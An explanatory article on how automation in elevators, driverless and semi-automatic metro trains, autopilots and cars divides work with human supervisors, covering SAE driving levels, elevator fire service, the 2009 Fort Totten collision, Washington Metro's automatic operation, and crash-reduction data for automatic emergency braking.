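# Automation in elevators, aircraft and cars, and why people still oversee it

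## What automated systems do and what they leave to people

Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person did or could do. People trust their lives to much of it. Elevators and some metro trains run without an operator on board, airline crews leave much of the flying to an autopilot, and cars now brake by themselves before a collision, steer themselves along motorways and, in some cities, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. People still have work to do with nearly all of these machines. A pilot sets the autopilot's altitude and watches the instruments, a driver watches the road while the car steers, and a technician periodically inspects the elevator's brakes. The amount of work varies greatly between machines, as does the case for having a person do it.

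Published definitions of automation tend to cover only work that people used to do. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, refers to functions "formerly carried out by a human". *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) uses nearly the same wording, and both take it from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Adding "or could do" would include machines that never replaced anybody in particular, such as automatic brakes. Even the wider definition would not cover the computers on some military aircraft, which de Winter and colleagues also mention. These aircraft are so unstable that they rely on a computer for rapid corrections that no pilot could make. If the computer fails, the aircraft cannot fly, so a human backup is not an option.

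### The control loop

Engineers describe most automation of this kind as a loop of four steps: sense, decide, act and check. Ordinary cruise control is a simple example. If a driver sets it to 100 km/h and a sensor measures the car's speed as 97, the controller calculates the shortfall and opens the throttle a little. The car speeds up, the sensor measures again, and the controller adjusts the throttle again, many times a second. Each new measurement checks the result of the last adjustment. A toaster on a timer has no such loop because it heats for two minutes without checking the bread.

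A common rule for the "decide" step is:

throttle = Kp × e + Ki × (the running total of e over time)

Here e is the set speed minus the measured speed, and Kp and Ki are constants that engineers tune. The first term reacts to the present shortfall. On its own, it leaves the car slightly slow on a long hill, because it supplies extra power only while the car is below the set speed. The second term removes the remaining shortfall because it keeps growing until the car is back at the set speed.

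Adaptive cruise control adds a second target, a gap to the car in front. A radar or camera measures the distance to that car and how fast the distance is changing. The desired gap usually grows with speed. It is the few metres the car would keep at a standstill, plus the distance it travels in a fixed number of seconds. With 5 metres and 1.5 seconds, a car doing 30 metres per second (108 km/h) should stay 50 metres behind the car in front. If the measured gap is 40 metres, the controller slows the car, even if it is below the speed the driver set. Once the car ahead turns off, the set speed becomes the target again. Each of these states is a mode, which determines what the automation controls and which target it follows.

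Neither version of cruise control checks anything beyond speed and gap. The controller will go on holding its target as precisely as before even if a hundred kilometres an hour is far too fast for a wet road, there is mud on the radar, or the car ahead is drifting onto the hard shoulder. The driver has to choose the target, notice when it no longer suits the road, and notice when the equipment has stopped working properly. This amounts to a second, slower control loop around the first one.

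### Which parts of the job the machine takes

The loop also gives a way to say how much of a job a machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. In adaptive cruise control the radar acquires a distance, the software works out that the gap is shrinking, the controller selects a gentle deceleration and the brakes apply it. (Checking is not a stage of its own, since it consists of acquiring information again.)

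Designers can automate each stage to any degree, independently of the others. A collision warning automates the first two stages almost completely and leaves the last two to the driver. A navigation app goes one stage further by proposing a choice, which the driver may ignore. Single-scale rankings, such as the ten-step one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in the 1970s, don't show which stages are automated, so two machines can both rank as "half automatic" and leave people with entirely different jobs.

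Parasuraman and colleagues argued that designers should choose the stages and extent of automation carefully, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Cruise control, a mild example, spares the driver the pedal work but adds the small duty of knowing what the system is following and judging whether it will handle what is ahead.

### The driving levels

Cars have a scale of their own. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, first issued it in January 2014 under the number J3016. The current revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out on 20 September 2026 with new one-line descriptions of the six levels. ISO/SAE's international twin of the standard (2021) is still the older text, which ISO has marked for revision. In the new wording the levels run roughly as follows:

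- Level 0: no driving automation.
- Level 1: the car supports the driver with steering or with speed. The driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed. Adaptive cruise control belongs here.
- Level 2: the car supports the driver with steering and speed together, and the driver has the same duties as at level 1.
- Level 3: the car drives under defined conditions, and a person must drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction.
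- Level 4: the car drives under defined conditions and does not need a human driver to reduce the risk.
- Level 5: the car drives in all conditions in which people can drive.

SAE International warns that these one-line descriptions are not the definitions, which take up much of a 52-page document. The names can also mislead. SAE's April 2021 edition called level 1 "driver assistance" and level 2 "partial driving automation", but in everyday use "driver assistance" mostly means level 2. Level 3 is conditional automation, and level 4 is what most people mean by a driverless car. No system had reached level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* (2026), a reference note in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

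Engineers call the "defined conditions" of levels 3 and 4 the system's operational design domain. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, lists road type, speed, weather and a geographic boundary as typical limits. A level 3 feature might work only in slow motorway traffic in dry weather. If the car goes outside any one of its limits, the carmaker no longer claims that it can drive itself.

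The fallback is whoever or whatever must bring the system to safety when the automation cannot continue. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, lists two triggers: a failure that affects the driving and, for some level 3 features, an exit from the operating domain. Either a person then resumes driving, or the person or the automated system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state. FAME treats driving and fallback as distinct abilities. A car may be able to drive itself down a motorway but unable to reach a minimal risk condition on its own when a sensor fails.

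At both level 3 and level 4, the car does all the driving within its operating domain, but the levels differ in who provides the fallback. At level 3 it is a person, who may look away from the road but has to respond to an alert. A level 4 car provides its own fallback. SAE International illustrated the difference in 2021 with two sequences of events. In the level 3 sequence, the person takes over after a failure, and if the person does not, the car may do something crude, such as stopping in its lane. In the level 4 sequence, the car loses power completely and still reaches a minimal risk condition without anyone's help.

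### Why a higher level is not a better system

SAE International assigns the levels according to what the designers expect the person and the machine to do, whether or not either does it well. A level 4 car is therefore not simply a more capable version of a level 2 car. In SAE's own example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, summarizes the rule for the public as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

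Two steering systems can both be level 2 even if one makes a dangerous error every ten kilometres and the other every hundred thousand, provided that their makers expect the driver to watch throughout. A shuttle bus that stops for every plastic bag can be level 4. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can pass through several levels in a single trip. SAE International describes the document that defines the levels as a taxonomy and expressly says it is not a safety standard.

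A system's automation level doesn't imply that it drives well, so regulators who want quality have to require it separately. In 2026, China released a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard requires these systems to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026).

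Carmakers' recent choices show that a car's automation level is only loosely related to its capability. Mercedes-Benz and BMW were the first two manufacturers to win approval for level 3 systems in Europe, but both have suspended development for the time being, citing cost and weak demand, according to *Η κούρσα για την αυτόνομη οδήγηση στρέφεται στα συστήματα Επιπέδου 2*, from the Greek business site newmoney. The industry has shifted investment towards elaborate level 2 systems, which can change lanes by themselves and let drivers take their hands off the wheel. These may feel much like level 3 to the driver, who must still watch the road and is still legally responsible.

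SAE International assigns no automation level to automatic emergency braking or electronic stability control, because these systems act only briefly when they detect danger and do not take over any part of the driving on a sustained basis. Older documents may classify them differently. The scale that the US road safety agency NHTSA published in 2013 put stability control at level 1 and stopped at level 4, which meant full self-driving for an entire trip, so "level 4" in a paper from those years has a different meaning from today's level 4.

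Some researchers dislike levels of automation altogether. In *The Human Side of Automation*, presented at a conference on automated vehicles, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (2014) complained that the approach has engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. He quoted a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which found studies of autonomy levels "not particularly helpful" to designers because they direct attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. Both objections are to using levels as a guide to design, and they apply much less to using levels to record who is supposed to do what.

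### Supervision and intervention

The 2026 wording for levels 1 and 2 names two human duties, supervision and intervention, and the distinction is useful for every kind of automation. Supervision is the routine part, which includes setting the machine's goals, watching it work, maintaining it, and being responsible for stepping in. Intervention is any human act that corrects, stops or replaces the automation. It is called a takeover when the person resumes direct control, but many interventions are smaller. For example, a pilot might correct a wrongly entered altitude and leave the autopilot on, or a passenger might press the stop button in an elevator.

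SAE's list of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, includes both supervision and takeover. At level 2, the driver supervises by deciding when to switch the system on and off, and must take over the entire driving task immediately whenever the situation requires it. At level 3, the driver checks beforehand that the vehicle is ready and that conditions suit the system. Once the system is running, the driver no longer has to watch it, but must still respond when needed.

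Supervision is constant and mostly uneventful, while an intervention may be needed once a year or never. Somebody can therefore supervise a machine blamelessly for a decade without anyone learning how well they would intervene. The time available to intervene also varies hugely. An airliner in trouble at 10 kilometres up may have several minutes before it would hit the ground, Norman pointed out, and its pilots train regularly in simulators. He estimated that a car driver would have one or two seconds, travelling at about 90 feet (27 metres) per second on a fast road, and most drivers never train again after their licence test.

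The table below shows how six automated systems and people divide the work in normal use. The rows for cars at levels 2 to 4 follow the roles in SAE International's (2021) chart for the public.

| System | Who performs the task | Who watches it | Who or what is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | The controller moves the car and works the doors; passengers choose the floor | Safety devices; no person continuously, though technicians inspect and maintain it | The elevator itself, which stops and holds; people then free the passengers |
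| Airliner autopilot | The autopilot, following targets that the crew set | The crew | The crew |
| Automatic emergency braking | The driver; the system brakes briefly when it detects an imminent collision | The driver watches the road, and the system's sensors cover it too | The driver, who must brake whether or not the system acts |
| Car at level 2 | The car steers and controls its speed; the driver does the rest | The driver, throughout | The driver, at once and often without warning |
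| Car at level 3 | The car, within its operating domain | The car; the driver may look away | The driver, after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| Car at level 4 | The car, within its operating domain | The car, sometimes with remote staff who give it advice | The car, which reaches a minimal risk condition |

Automatic braking reverses the roles shown in the other rows. The person drives, and the system intervenes if the person makes a mistake.

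### The argument for human oversight

Explanations of why automated systems still need a person are usually short. De Winter and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2022 that automation in open, unstructured environments still required some form of human supervision or correction. They noted that computer vision could not read the social cues of pedestrians and cyclists, then went straight on to how people and automation should divide the driving.

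However, a machine's limits alone don't show that a person should supervise it and stand ready to intervene. A person helps only if they can do better than the machine and notice the problem in time. The full argument for supervision has four premises, all of which must hold for the same system in the same conditions. A premise that holds for an airliner at cruising altitude may not hold for a car in traffic.

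1. The automation will meet situations it cannot handle. These include broken equipment and conditions outside the operating domain, and also cases in which every part works as designed and the result is still wrong.

2. A person can handle those situations better. The comparison is with whatever the automation would do if left alone, which may be to carry on regardless or may be to stop safely. It also concerns the difficult situations specifically, so a person's average skill does not settle it.

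3. That person can notice the problem and act in time. "That person" means whoever actually has the job, after hours in which nothing happened, with the information and the seconds that the situation allows.

4. Keeping the person there does not cost more safety than it adds. The costs to count include interventions that interrupt automation which was working correctly, as well as any precautions that designers leave out because they expect a human to be watching.

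## Elevators and driverless trains, which can stop safely

In the first half of the twentieth century, an elevator in a large public building usually had an operator. The operator opened and closed the doors by hand, kept the car from getting overcrowded, took floor requests, and set the car's direction and speed with a large lever. Stopping took the most skill, because moving the lever a moment late left the car above or below the floor, and passengers could trip on the step.

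Engineers automated these tasks one at a time over about a century. The replacements are mostly simple devices, and none depends on understanding what is happening in the building.

### How machines took over each task

An automatic elevator levels itself with a control loop much like the one in cruise control. Sensors measure the car's height in the shaft, and the controller slows the car according to a planned speed curve until it lines up with the floor's marker. The ropes stretch slightly as people step in, so many elevators keep measuring while the doors are open and correct the height by a few millimetres.

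An elevator door is dangerous if someone can open it onto an empty shaft. In most modern designs the car's door pulls the landing door open, so a landing door normally opens only where a car is standing. Each landing door also has an interlock, a lock with an electrical contact that closes only when the door is shut and locked. All the contacts are on one circuit, so any unlocked door cuts the current to the motor and to the electromagnet that holds the brake off. A spring then applies the brake and the car stops. A power failure stops the car in the same way.

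The overspeed governor protects against a fall. A thin rope attached to the car loops over a pulley at the top of the shaft, so the pulley turns as fast as the car moves. Weights on the pulley swing outwards as it speeds up. At a set speed, which European and American codes put at no less than 115 per cent of the car's rated speed, the weights trip a catch that grips the rope. As the car continues to descend, the stopped rope pulls wedges against the steel guide rails until the car stops. This works without electricity. Elisha Otis built a cruder version in 1852, in which the tension of the hoisting rope held back a spring. If the rope broke, the spring pushed catches into toothed rails.

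Push buttons replaced telling an operator which floor you wanted. The classic rule is for the elevator to keep going in one direction, stopping wherever someone has asked to travel that way, and to reverse when no calls remain ahead. Relays could carry out this rule long before there were computers.

Fully automatic elevators were on sale by 1900, but passengers were reluctant to use them. Strikes showed building owners how much they depended on operators. When 17,000 New York operators walked out in April 1920, tenants and firemen ran the cars themselves, and newspapers reported several deaths. In September 1945 some 15,000 workers struck, and about 1.5 million New Yorkers would not cross the picket lines or climb the stairs. To reassure passengers, manufacturers added stop buttons, emergency telephones and soothing recorded voices, and in the 1950s Otis promoted automation in its advertising.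 A few places kept attendants to reassure riders even after the elevators no longer needed operators. New York's subway automated the elevators at five deep stations in the 1970s but kept attendants in them, and riders protested when the transit authority tried to remove them decades later.

### Why stopping is enough

Elevators had a minimal risk condition long before engineers working on automated driving introduced the term. In this stable state, the elevator is stopped in the shaft with its brake on and its doors shut.

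An elevator can easily stop safely because few things can happen to it. The shaft is closed, so nobody wanders into the car's path. The car moves only up and down, so the controller never has to choose between braking and swerving, or find a place to pull over. A stopped elevator also endangers almost nobody, since the passengers are standing on a solid floor and nothing is about to hit them from behind. An airliner cannot stop in flight, and a driverless car that stops in traffic can be a hazard.

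This is why elevators could do without an operator even though they still break down. Supervision is justified only if a person can do better than the machine would alone, and an elevator that breaks down stops by itself. An operator could hardly improve on that. Stopping still carries some risk, because a passenger may fall ill while waiting, and frightened people sometimes force the doors and fall while climbing out. But trapped passengers need someone to talk to and someone to free them, and neither has to ride in the car all day.

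### When there is a fire

An elevator can usually stop safely, but during a fire, an elevator car stopped between floors may fill with smoke. Running as normal may be worse, because an ordinary elevator answers every call, including one from the burning floor, and opens its doors there.

The American elevator code handles fires in two phases, together called firefighters' service. Phase I is automatic. When a smoke detector goes off in an elevator lobby, the shaft or the machine room, or someone turns a key switch in the main lobby, the cars cancel all their calls, travel without stopping to a designated floor, open their doors and stay there. If the smoke is on that floor, they go to an alternate one. The minimal risk condition in a fire is therefore an empty car stopped at an exit floor, rather than a car stopped wherever it happens to be.

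In Phase II, a firefighter takes control by turning a key inside the car. The landing buttons then have no effect, and the car goes only where the firefighter sends it. On arrival, the doors stay shut until the firefighter presses the door-open button, and they close again if the firefighter lets go before they are fully open. The firefighter can therefore look at the corridor through a narrow gap. A warning light in the shape of a fire helmet flashes if smoke reaches the machine room or the shaft, so the crew knows to get out while the elevator still works.

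In a fire, firefighters do better than the controller because they know which floors are burning and where people are trapped, and an elevator has no sensor for most of that. The conditions for a takeover are also nearly ideal. The firefighter has trained for the procedure, starts it deliberately from a stationary car, and doesn't have to act within a few seconds. The takeover is only partial, since the controller still levels the car and the interlocks and the governor still work.

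### The work that people still do on elevators

Nobody watches an elevator continuously, but its safety depends on devices that may not act for years, so people have to check that they still work. American practice is to test the safety equipment every year and to retest the governor and the wedges with a full load every five years. British workplace rules require a competent person to examine a passenger lift thoroughly at least every six months. European Union law requires every new elevator car to have a permanent two-way link to a rescue service, whose staff talk to trapped passengers and send a technician or the fire brigade.

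Much of the remaining danger falls on the people who do this work. US federal records from the 1990s and early 2000s show about 30 deaths a year involving elevators and escalators, mostly elevators. Almost half of those killed, including mechanics in the shaft, were working in or near the machines. These figures are old. With several hundred thousand elevators in the country, the risk of any one ride was minute.

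### How trains differ from elevators

A metro train also has a fixed path, and its operators can aim for the same arrangement. The international standard for urban railways describes how far they have gone in grades of automation:

- Grade 1: a driver starts and stops the train and works the doors, while protective equipment guards against some errors.
- Grade 2: the train drives itself between stations, and a driver in the cab closes the doors, watches the track and handles emergencies. London's Victoria line works this way.
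- Grade 3: no driver sits in the cab, but an attendant on board works the doors and can drive in an emergency, as on London's Docklands Light Railway.
- Grade 4: the train needs no staff on board. Vancouver's SkyTrain and the Dubai Metro are examples.

The grades mostly describe the staff on the train. The machinery has two main parts. Automatic train protection keeps trains apart and enforces speed limits. Automatic train operation drives the train and stops it at the platform. A grade 2 train uses both, and a manually driven train normally still has automatic train protection.

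A railway lacks two of the elevator's advantages. People can fall or climb onto the track, so many driverless lines have platform doors, which open together with the train's doors and turn the track into something like an elevator shaft. Trains also share a track, so a stopped train is safe only if the next one stops too.

Even a well-separated track can be obstructed. In May 2023 a construction crane fell onto the Green line in Taichung, Taiwan, while a driverless train was standing at a nearby station. The train then set off and hit the crane. Attendants had alerted the control centre, but staff there needed about 20 seconds to apply the emergency brakes remotely, which was too long to prevent the collision.

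As trains run with fewer staff on board, controllers take on more of the work. They watch the traffic, rearrange it after a breakdown and direct evacuations. They may also send someone to drive a failed train by hand, when the usual protection may no longer be working. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a driver sent to a failed driverless train drove it in the wrong direction and hit another train, injuring 213 people. The automatic protection did not intervene because the system was no longer tracking the failed train. On Shanghai's Line 10 in 2011, two trains collided under manual operation after a power loss had disabled the signals, injuring more than 280 people.

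### The Fort Totten collision

On 22 June 2009, a train on the Red Line of Washington's Metro hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the moving train's operator. The moving train was in automatic mode at grade 2, so its operator was in the cab to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), describes the sequence of events.

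Metro located its trains with track circuits. A transmitter sends a coded signal along a section of rail to a receiver, and the system treats the section as vacant while the signal arrives. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the system treats the section as occupied. A broken wire or a dead transmitter has the same effect, which stops trains needlessly but safely.

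At Fort Totten the equipment failed in the opposite way, counting a section of track as vacant when a train was on it. A fault in the transmitter produced a stray signal that leaked through the equipment racks to the receiver and resembled the real one. Workers had replaced part of the circuit on 16 and 17 June, and technicians then had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent to make the circuit work. At that power the stray signal was strong enough to cause the error, and the circuit missed almost every train for five days.

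Most of those trains rolled through the faulty section. When the circuit missed a train, the train received no speed command. Its equipment treated this as an order to stop, but momentum usually carried the train into the next section, where it was detected again. On 22 June, congestion ahead had slowed one train to about 25 mph (40 km/h) when it entered the faulty section, and it stopped entirely inside. The train behind had stopped automatically, but about 17 seconds later it received a command to proceed at 55 mph (89 km/h) and accelerated towards the undetected train.

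Its operator pressed the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stationary train, and she could not see its whole rear until she was 470 feet (143 metres) away. The investigators calculated that if she had braked at that instant, the trains would still have collided at about 24 mph. A three-second delay would have raised that to 44 mph, close to the estimated actual speed of 49 mph. She also had good reason to hesitate, because trains on this line routinely stopped and restarted automatically behind other trains.

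Metro also had people supervising the trains from a control room, and they had no realistic chance to prevent the crash either. Their computer produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, some 3,000 of them for circuits that appeared to have missed a train, and the alarms cleared themselves without anyone acknowledging them. The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to know of the danger.

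Maintenance staff had a much better chance to catch the fault. After two near-collisions near Rosslyn station in 2005, also caused by a circuit that missed trains, Metro's engineers introduced a stricter test. It required technicians to imitate a train by laying a metal connection across the rails in the middle of the track section as well as at the ends. None of the technicians investigators interviewed knew of the new test. The mechanics who checked the Fort Totten circuit the day after the replacement followed the old procedure, which required only one connection, near the transmitter. In tests after the crash, the faulty circuit reliably detected the connection only in that position.

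### Washington's return to automatic operation

Metro switched to manual driving after the crash and kept it for about fifteen years. This precaution was weaker than it sounds, because it did not restore the train detection that manual trains also relied on. The train that was struck had been under manual control, and the investigators pointed out that the circuit was failing to detect trains in both modes. Randy Clarke, the head of the transit agency WMATA, made a similar point in ABC News' *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026), where he distinguished the failure at Fort Totten from the "cruise control-like" system that drives the trains.

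Automatic driving returned to the Red Line in December 2024 and to the whole network on 15 June 2025, with an operator still in every cab. The problems since then have mostly been with trains stopping in the wrong place. The Red Line had more than 200 station overruns in about four months, roughly 38 per cent of them by three or more cars, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system*. The regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), delayed the extension to other lines. One of its directors said the system "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations", according to WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service*.

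Some overruns happened because operators were pressing a button that cancels the station stop, as officials explained in WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025). The regulator required the button to be disabled on the newest cars as a condition of the wider rollout. Even so, overruns rose from 111 between January and late October 2024, when people mostly drove, to 538 in the same months of 2025, when trains ran mainly in automatic mode, according to WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025). The 2025 figure is about 1.8 a day. In June 2026, WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026) reported an average of 7.5 a day. The rate may have risen, or the two agencies may count overruns differently.

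An overrun is a failure of the driving system, but it does not by itself bring trains closer to a collision. The main hazard is that doors open where there is no platform, which an operator in the cab can prevent. Passing a red signal is more serious. WMATA reports no cases in automatic mode since the network-wide launch. Across all modes, WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection ATP Cut Out Inspection* (2026) counts about one a month in 2025 and six in the first 14 weeks of 2026. If both records are right, people were driving in all six of the 2026 cases.

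That comparison makes automation look somewhat better than it is, because human operators drive in the harder conditions. The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025) notes that Metro does not use automatic mode in bad weather, when trains in both directions share a single track, or when workers are on the line. Automatic driving also accounts for only part of the gain in speed. The average trip has fallen from 25 minutes to 23.5, but Metro raised its top speed to 75 mph in the same period, according to Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*.

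In April 2026 the agency's board backed a $913 million plan to modernize the Red Line, including platform walls with doors that open when the train's doors do. The Metro workers' union objected that nobody had consulted it. Trains could run with nobody in the cab by 2032, according to FOX 5's *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains*, or 2033, according to ABC News. Clarke said that people would still maintain the tracks and respond to emergencies. With nobody in the cab, the control room would have to handle more of the emergency response, and it may not be ready. WMSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) found that Metro had too few rail traffic controllers and no reliable radio system for daily operations or emergencies.

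## Automatic braking and other systems that correct the operator

A protective system is automation that stays idle until it detects danger, then acts briefly. Elevator overspeed governors and automatic train protection on metros are examples, and passengers don't notice them on an ordinary trip. Cars and aircraft also have protective systems, but because a person is at the controls, much of the danger comes from that person's mistakes. These systems therefore correct the driver or pilot, unlike cruise control, which relies on the driver to correct it.

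Electronic stability control uses the steering angle and speed to calculate how fast the car should be turning, and a gyroscope to measure how fast it is turning. If the car is starting to spin or is continuing straight instead of turning, the system brakes a single wheel to correct its course. A driver couldn't do this because the pedal works all four brakes together. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is harder to design because the driver can also brake, so the software has to estimate whether they will do so in time.

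### The last three seconds before a collision

Most AEB systems use a camera, a radar or both. The radar measures an object's distance by timing an echo, and its relative speed from the change in the echo's frequency. Radar is poor at identifying objects, and a bridge or a metal plate in the road can return a strong echo. The camera is better at recognizing a car or a pedestrian and determining which lane it is in, but it must estimate distance from the image.

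The software then links successive measurements of the same object into a track. It usually needs several consistent measurements before it treats the object as real. It projects the object's path forward, projects the car's own path from its speed and steering, and checks whether the two meet. If they do, it calculates the time to collision:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

It can also calculate how hard the car would have to brake to stop short of the object:

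deceleration needed = closing speed² ÷ (2 × distance)

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary queue at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and nobody touches the brakes. Full braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 metres per second every second. The exact thresholds differ between carmakers, but a typical sequence looks like this:

| Time to collision | Distance | Deceleration needed | What happens |
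|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 42 m | 2.3 m/s² | Nothing, since many attentive drivers would only now be starting to brake |
| 2.4 s | 33 m | 2.9 m/s² | Last useful moment to warn a driver who takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes fully |
| 1.5 s | 21 m | 4.6 m/s² | Partial braking, in systems that use it |
| 0.9 s | 12 m | 8.0 m/s² | Full braking |

Once braking begins, the car needs 12 metres to stop, whether the driver or the machine applies the brakes. The driver covers another 21 metres while reacting, so the machine can start braking about a second and a half after the driver would have to start reacting, and still stop in time. Real brakes take a few tenths of a second to reach full pressure, which reduces that advantage.

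Braking that starts too late to prevent a crash still makes it less severe. If full braking began only 0.6 seconds before impact, the car would hit the queue at 28 km/h instead of 50, with less than a third of the kinetic energy.

### Why the system waits, and what happens when it is wrong

Predictions improve as the moment of impact approaches. A pedestrian walking towards the kerb at 1.5 metres per second may step into the road or stop. The two possible positions are three metres apart after two seconds, but less than a metre apart after half a second. Waiting also gives the driver time to brake or swerve, in which case the system does not need to intervene.

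Designers of automatic braking have to be even more cautious because real emergencies are so rare. Software that assesses the road ten times a second makes about 11 million assessments a year in a car driven for 300 hours. If one in ten million wrongly triggered the brakes, the driver would get about one false activation a year, while most drivers go for years without needing a genuine one.

A false activation can cause the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent, because the driver behind doesn't expect a car to brake hard when the road ahead is clear. The vehicle may also lose control on a slippery surface. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes how truck driver Carrie Moore's vehicle jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after a false activation and nearly hit the median. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks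 after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, and the investigation was still open in late 2026. Truckers have also blamed overpass shadows and guardrails on curves for false activations. Because these are complaints, mostly about heavy trucks, they don't show how often cars brake without cause.

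The main reason to let drivers override AEB is that it can brake when there is no danger. UN Regulation 152, which covers AEB in cars in Europe and many other countries, requires that drivers be able to interrupt the braking. It gives the examples of pressing the accelerator all the way down and using the indicator, both of which suggest that the driver is awake and acting deliberately. An inattentive driver is unlikely to do either in the last second before a crash, so the override only slightly reduces protection in the cases AEB is designed for.

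The faster a car is moving, the harder it is for the system to delay braking. The time needed to brake to a stop grows in proportion to speed. At 100 km/h a car needs 48 metres to stop, so full braking has to begin 1.7 seconds before impact. Swerving takes about the same time at any speed, roughly 0.9 seconds to move two metres sideways at a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s². At 50 km/h the system can therefore wait until the driver barely has time to swerve. At 100 km/h it must brake while the driver still has most of a second to start steering around the obstacle, and some drivers were about to do so.

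### How many crashes automatic braking prevents

The largest body of evidence comes from PARTS, a partnership in which US carmakers and NHTSA pool data for the non-profit MITRE to analyze. The partnership's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, which MITRE matched with police crash reports from 16 states.

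Cars with AEB tend to be newer and may cover different distances from cars without it, so a simple count of crashes would mislead. PARTS compared two kinds of crash instead. AEB should reduce the number of times a car runs into the back of another, but it should have no effect on how often another car runs into the back of it. The number of times a group of cars is struck from behind therefore serves as a measure of how much those cars are on the road. The calculation is:

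effectiveness = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without AEB)

If cars without AEB struck 100 vehicles for every 100 times they were struck, and cars with it struck 51, AEB would be 49 per cent effective. PARTS also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the car's model year.

The reduction for all crashes was 49.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.5 to 49.7. For crashes in which the police recorded at least a minor injury, it was 55.3 per cent. For fatal or serious crashes it was 41.8 per cent, with a wider interval of 36.2 to 46.9. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB is not designed to handle. The systems have also improved. The reduction for all crashes was 45.5 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023.

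The interval for all crashes is narrow because the sample is large, but it doesn't cover errors in the method. False activations could cause one such error. If hard automatic braking gets cars hit from behind more often, the "struck" count is no longer neutral, and the formula overstates AEB's benefit. The bias would probably be modest. If AEB raised the number of struck crashes by 5 per cent, the true reduction in striking crashes would be about 47 per cent instead of 49. PARTS also cites a separate analysis using actual mileage that supports its choice of comparison.

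The figure also includes the effect of forward collision warning, which every car with AEB in the study had, so some of the prevented crashes are ones in which an alerted driver braked. PARTS had no record of whether AEB was switched on at the time of the crash, which would make the figure an underestimate for systems actually in use. Because the data come from ordinary drivers on real roads, the figure already accounts for any tendency of AEB to make people less careful about the car in front.

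Correcting the steering has reduced crashes much less than automatic braking has. Lane departure warning on its own produced no clear reduction in crashes where a single vehicle left the road. Adding lane keeping assistance, which nudges the car back when it drifts, reduced these crashes by 5.3 per cent. PARTS cites earlier research showing that drivers use lane systems less than other features, so the effect may be small partly because many people have turned them off.

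### Pedestrians, darkness and speed

The benefit is smaller and much less certain for pedestrians. PARTS found that pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 8.5 per cent, with an interval of 3.6 to 13.2. An earlier, smaller study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found a reduction of 27 per cent, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022). The two studies used different vehicles, and PARTS counted cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs as well as pedestrians. These differences may explain some of the gap, but nobody has fully accounted for it.

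In the IIHS data, pedestrian AEB cut the odds of a crash by 32 per cent in daylight and by 33 per cent on lit roads at night, but made no difference on unlit roads at night, according to Streetsblog USA (2022). It also made no difference where the speed limit was above 50 mph (80 km/h). Pedestrians are most likely to die in these conditions. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). A system can therefore prevent a quarter of pedestrian crashes but a much smaller share of pedestrian deaths. Cicchino's *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), the paper behind the crash-reduction figures, recommends better headlights and changes to the roads alongside AEB.

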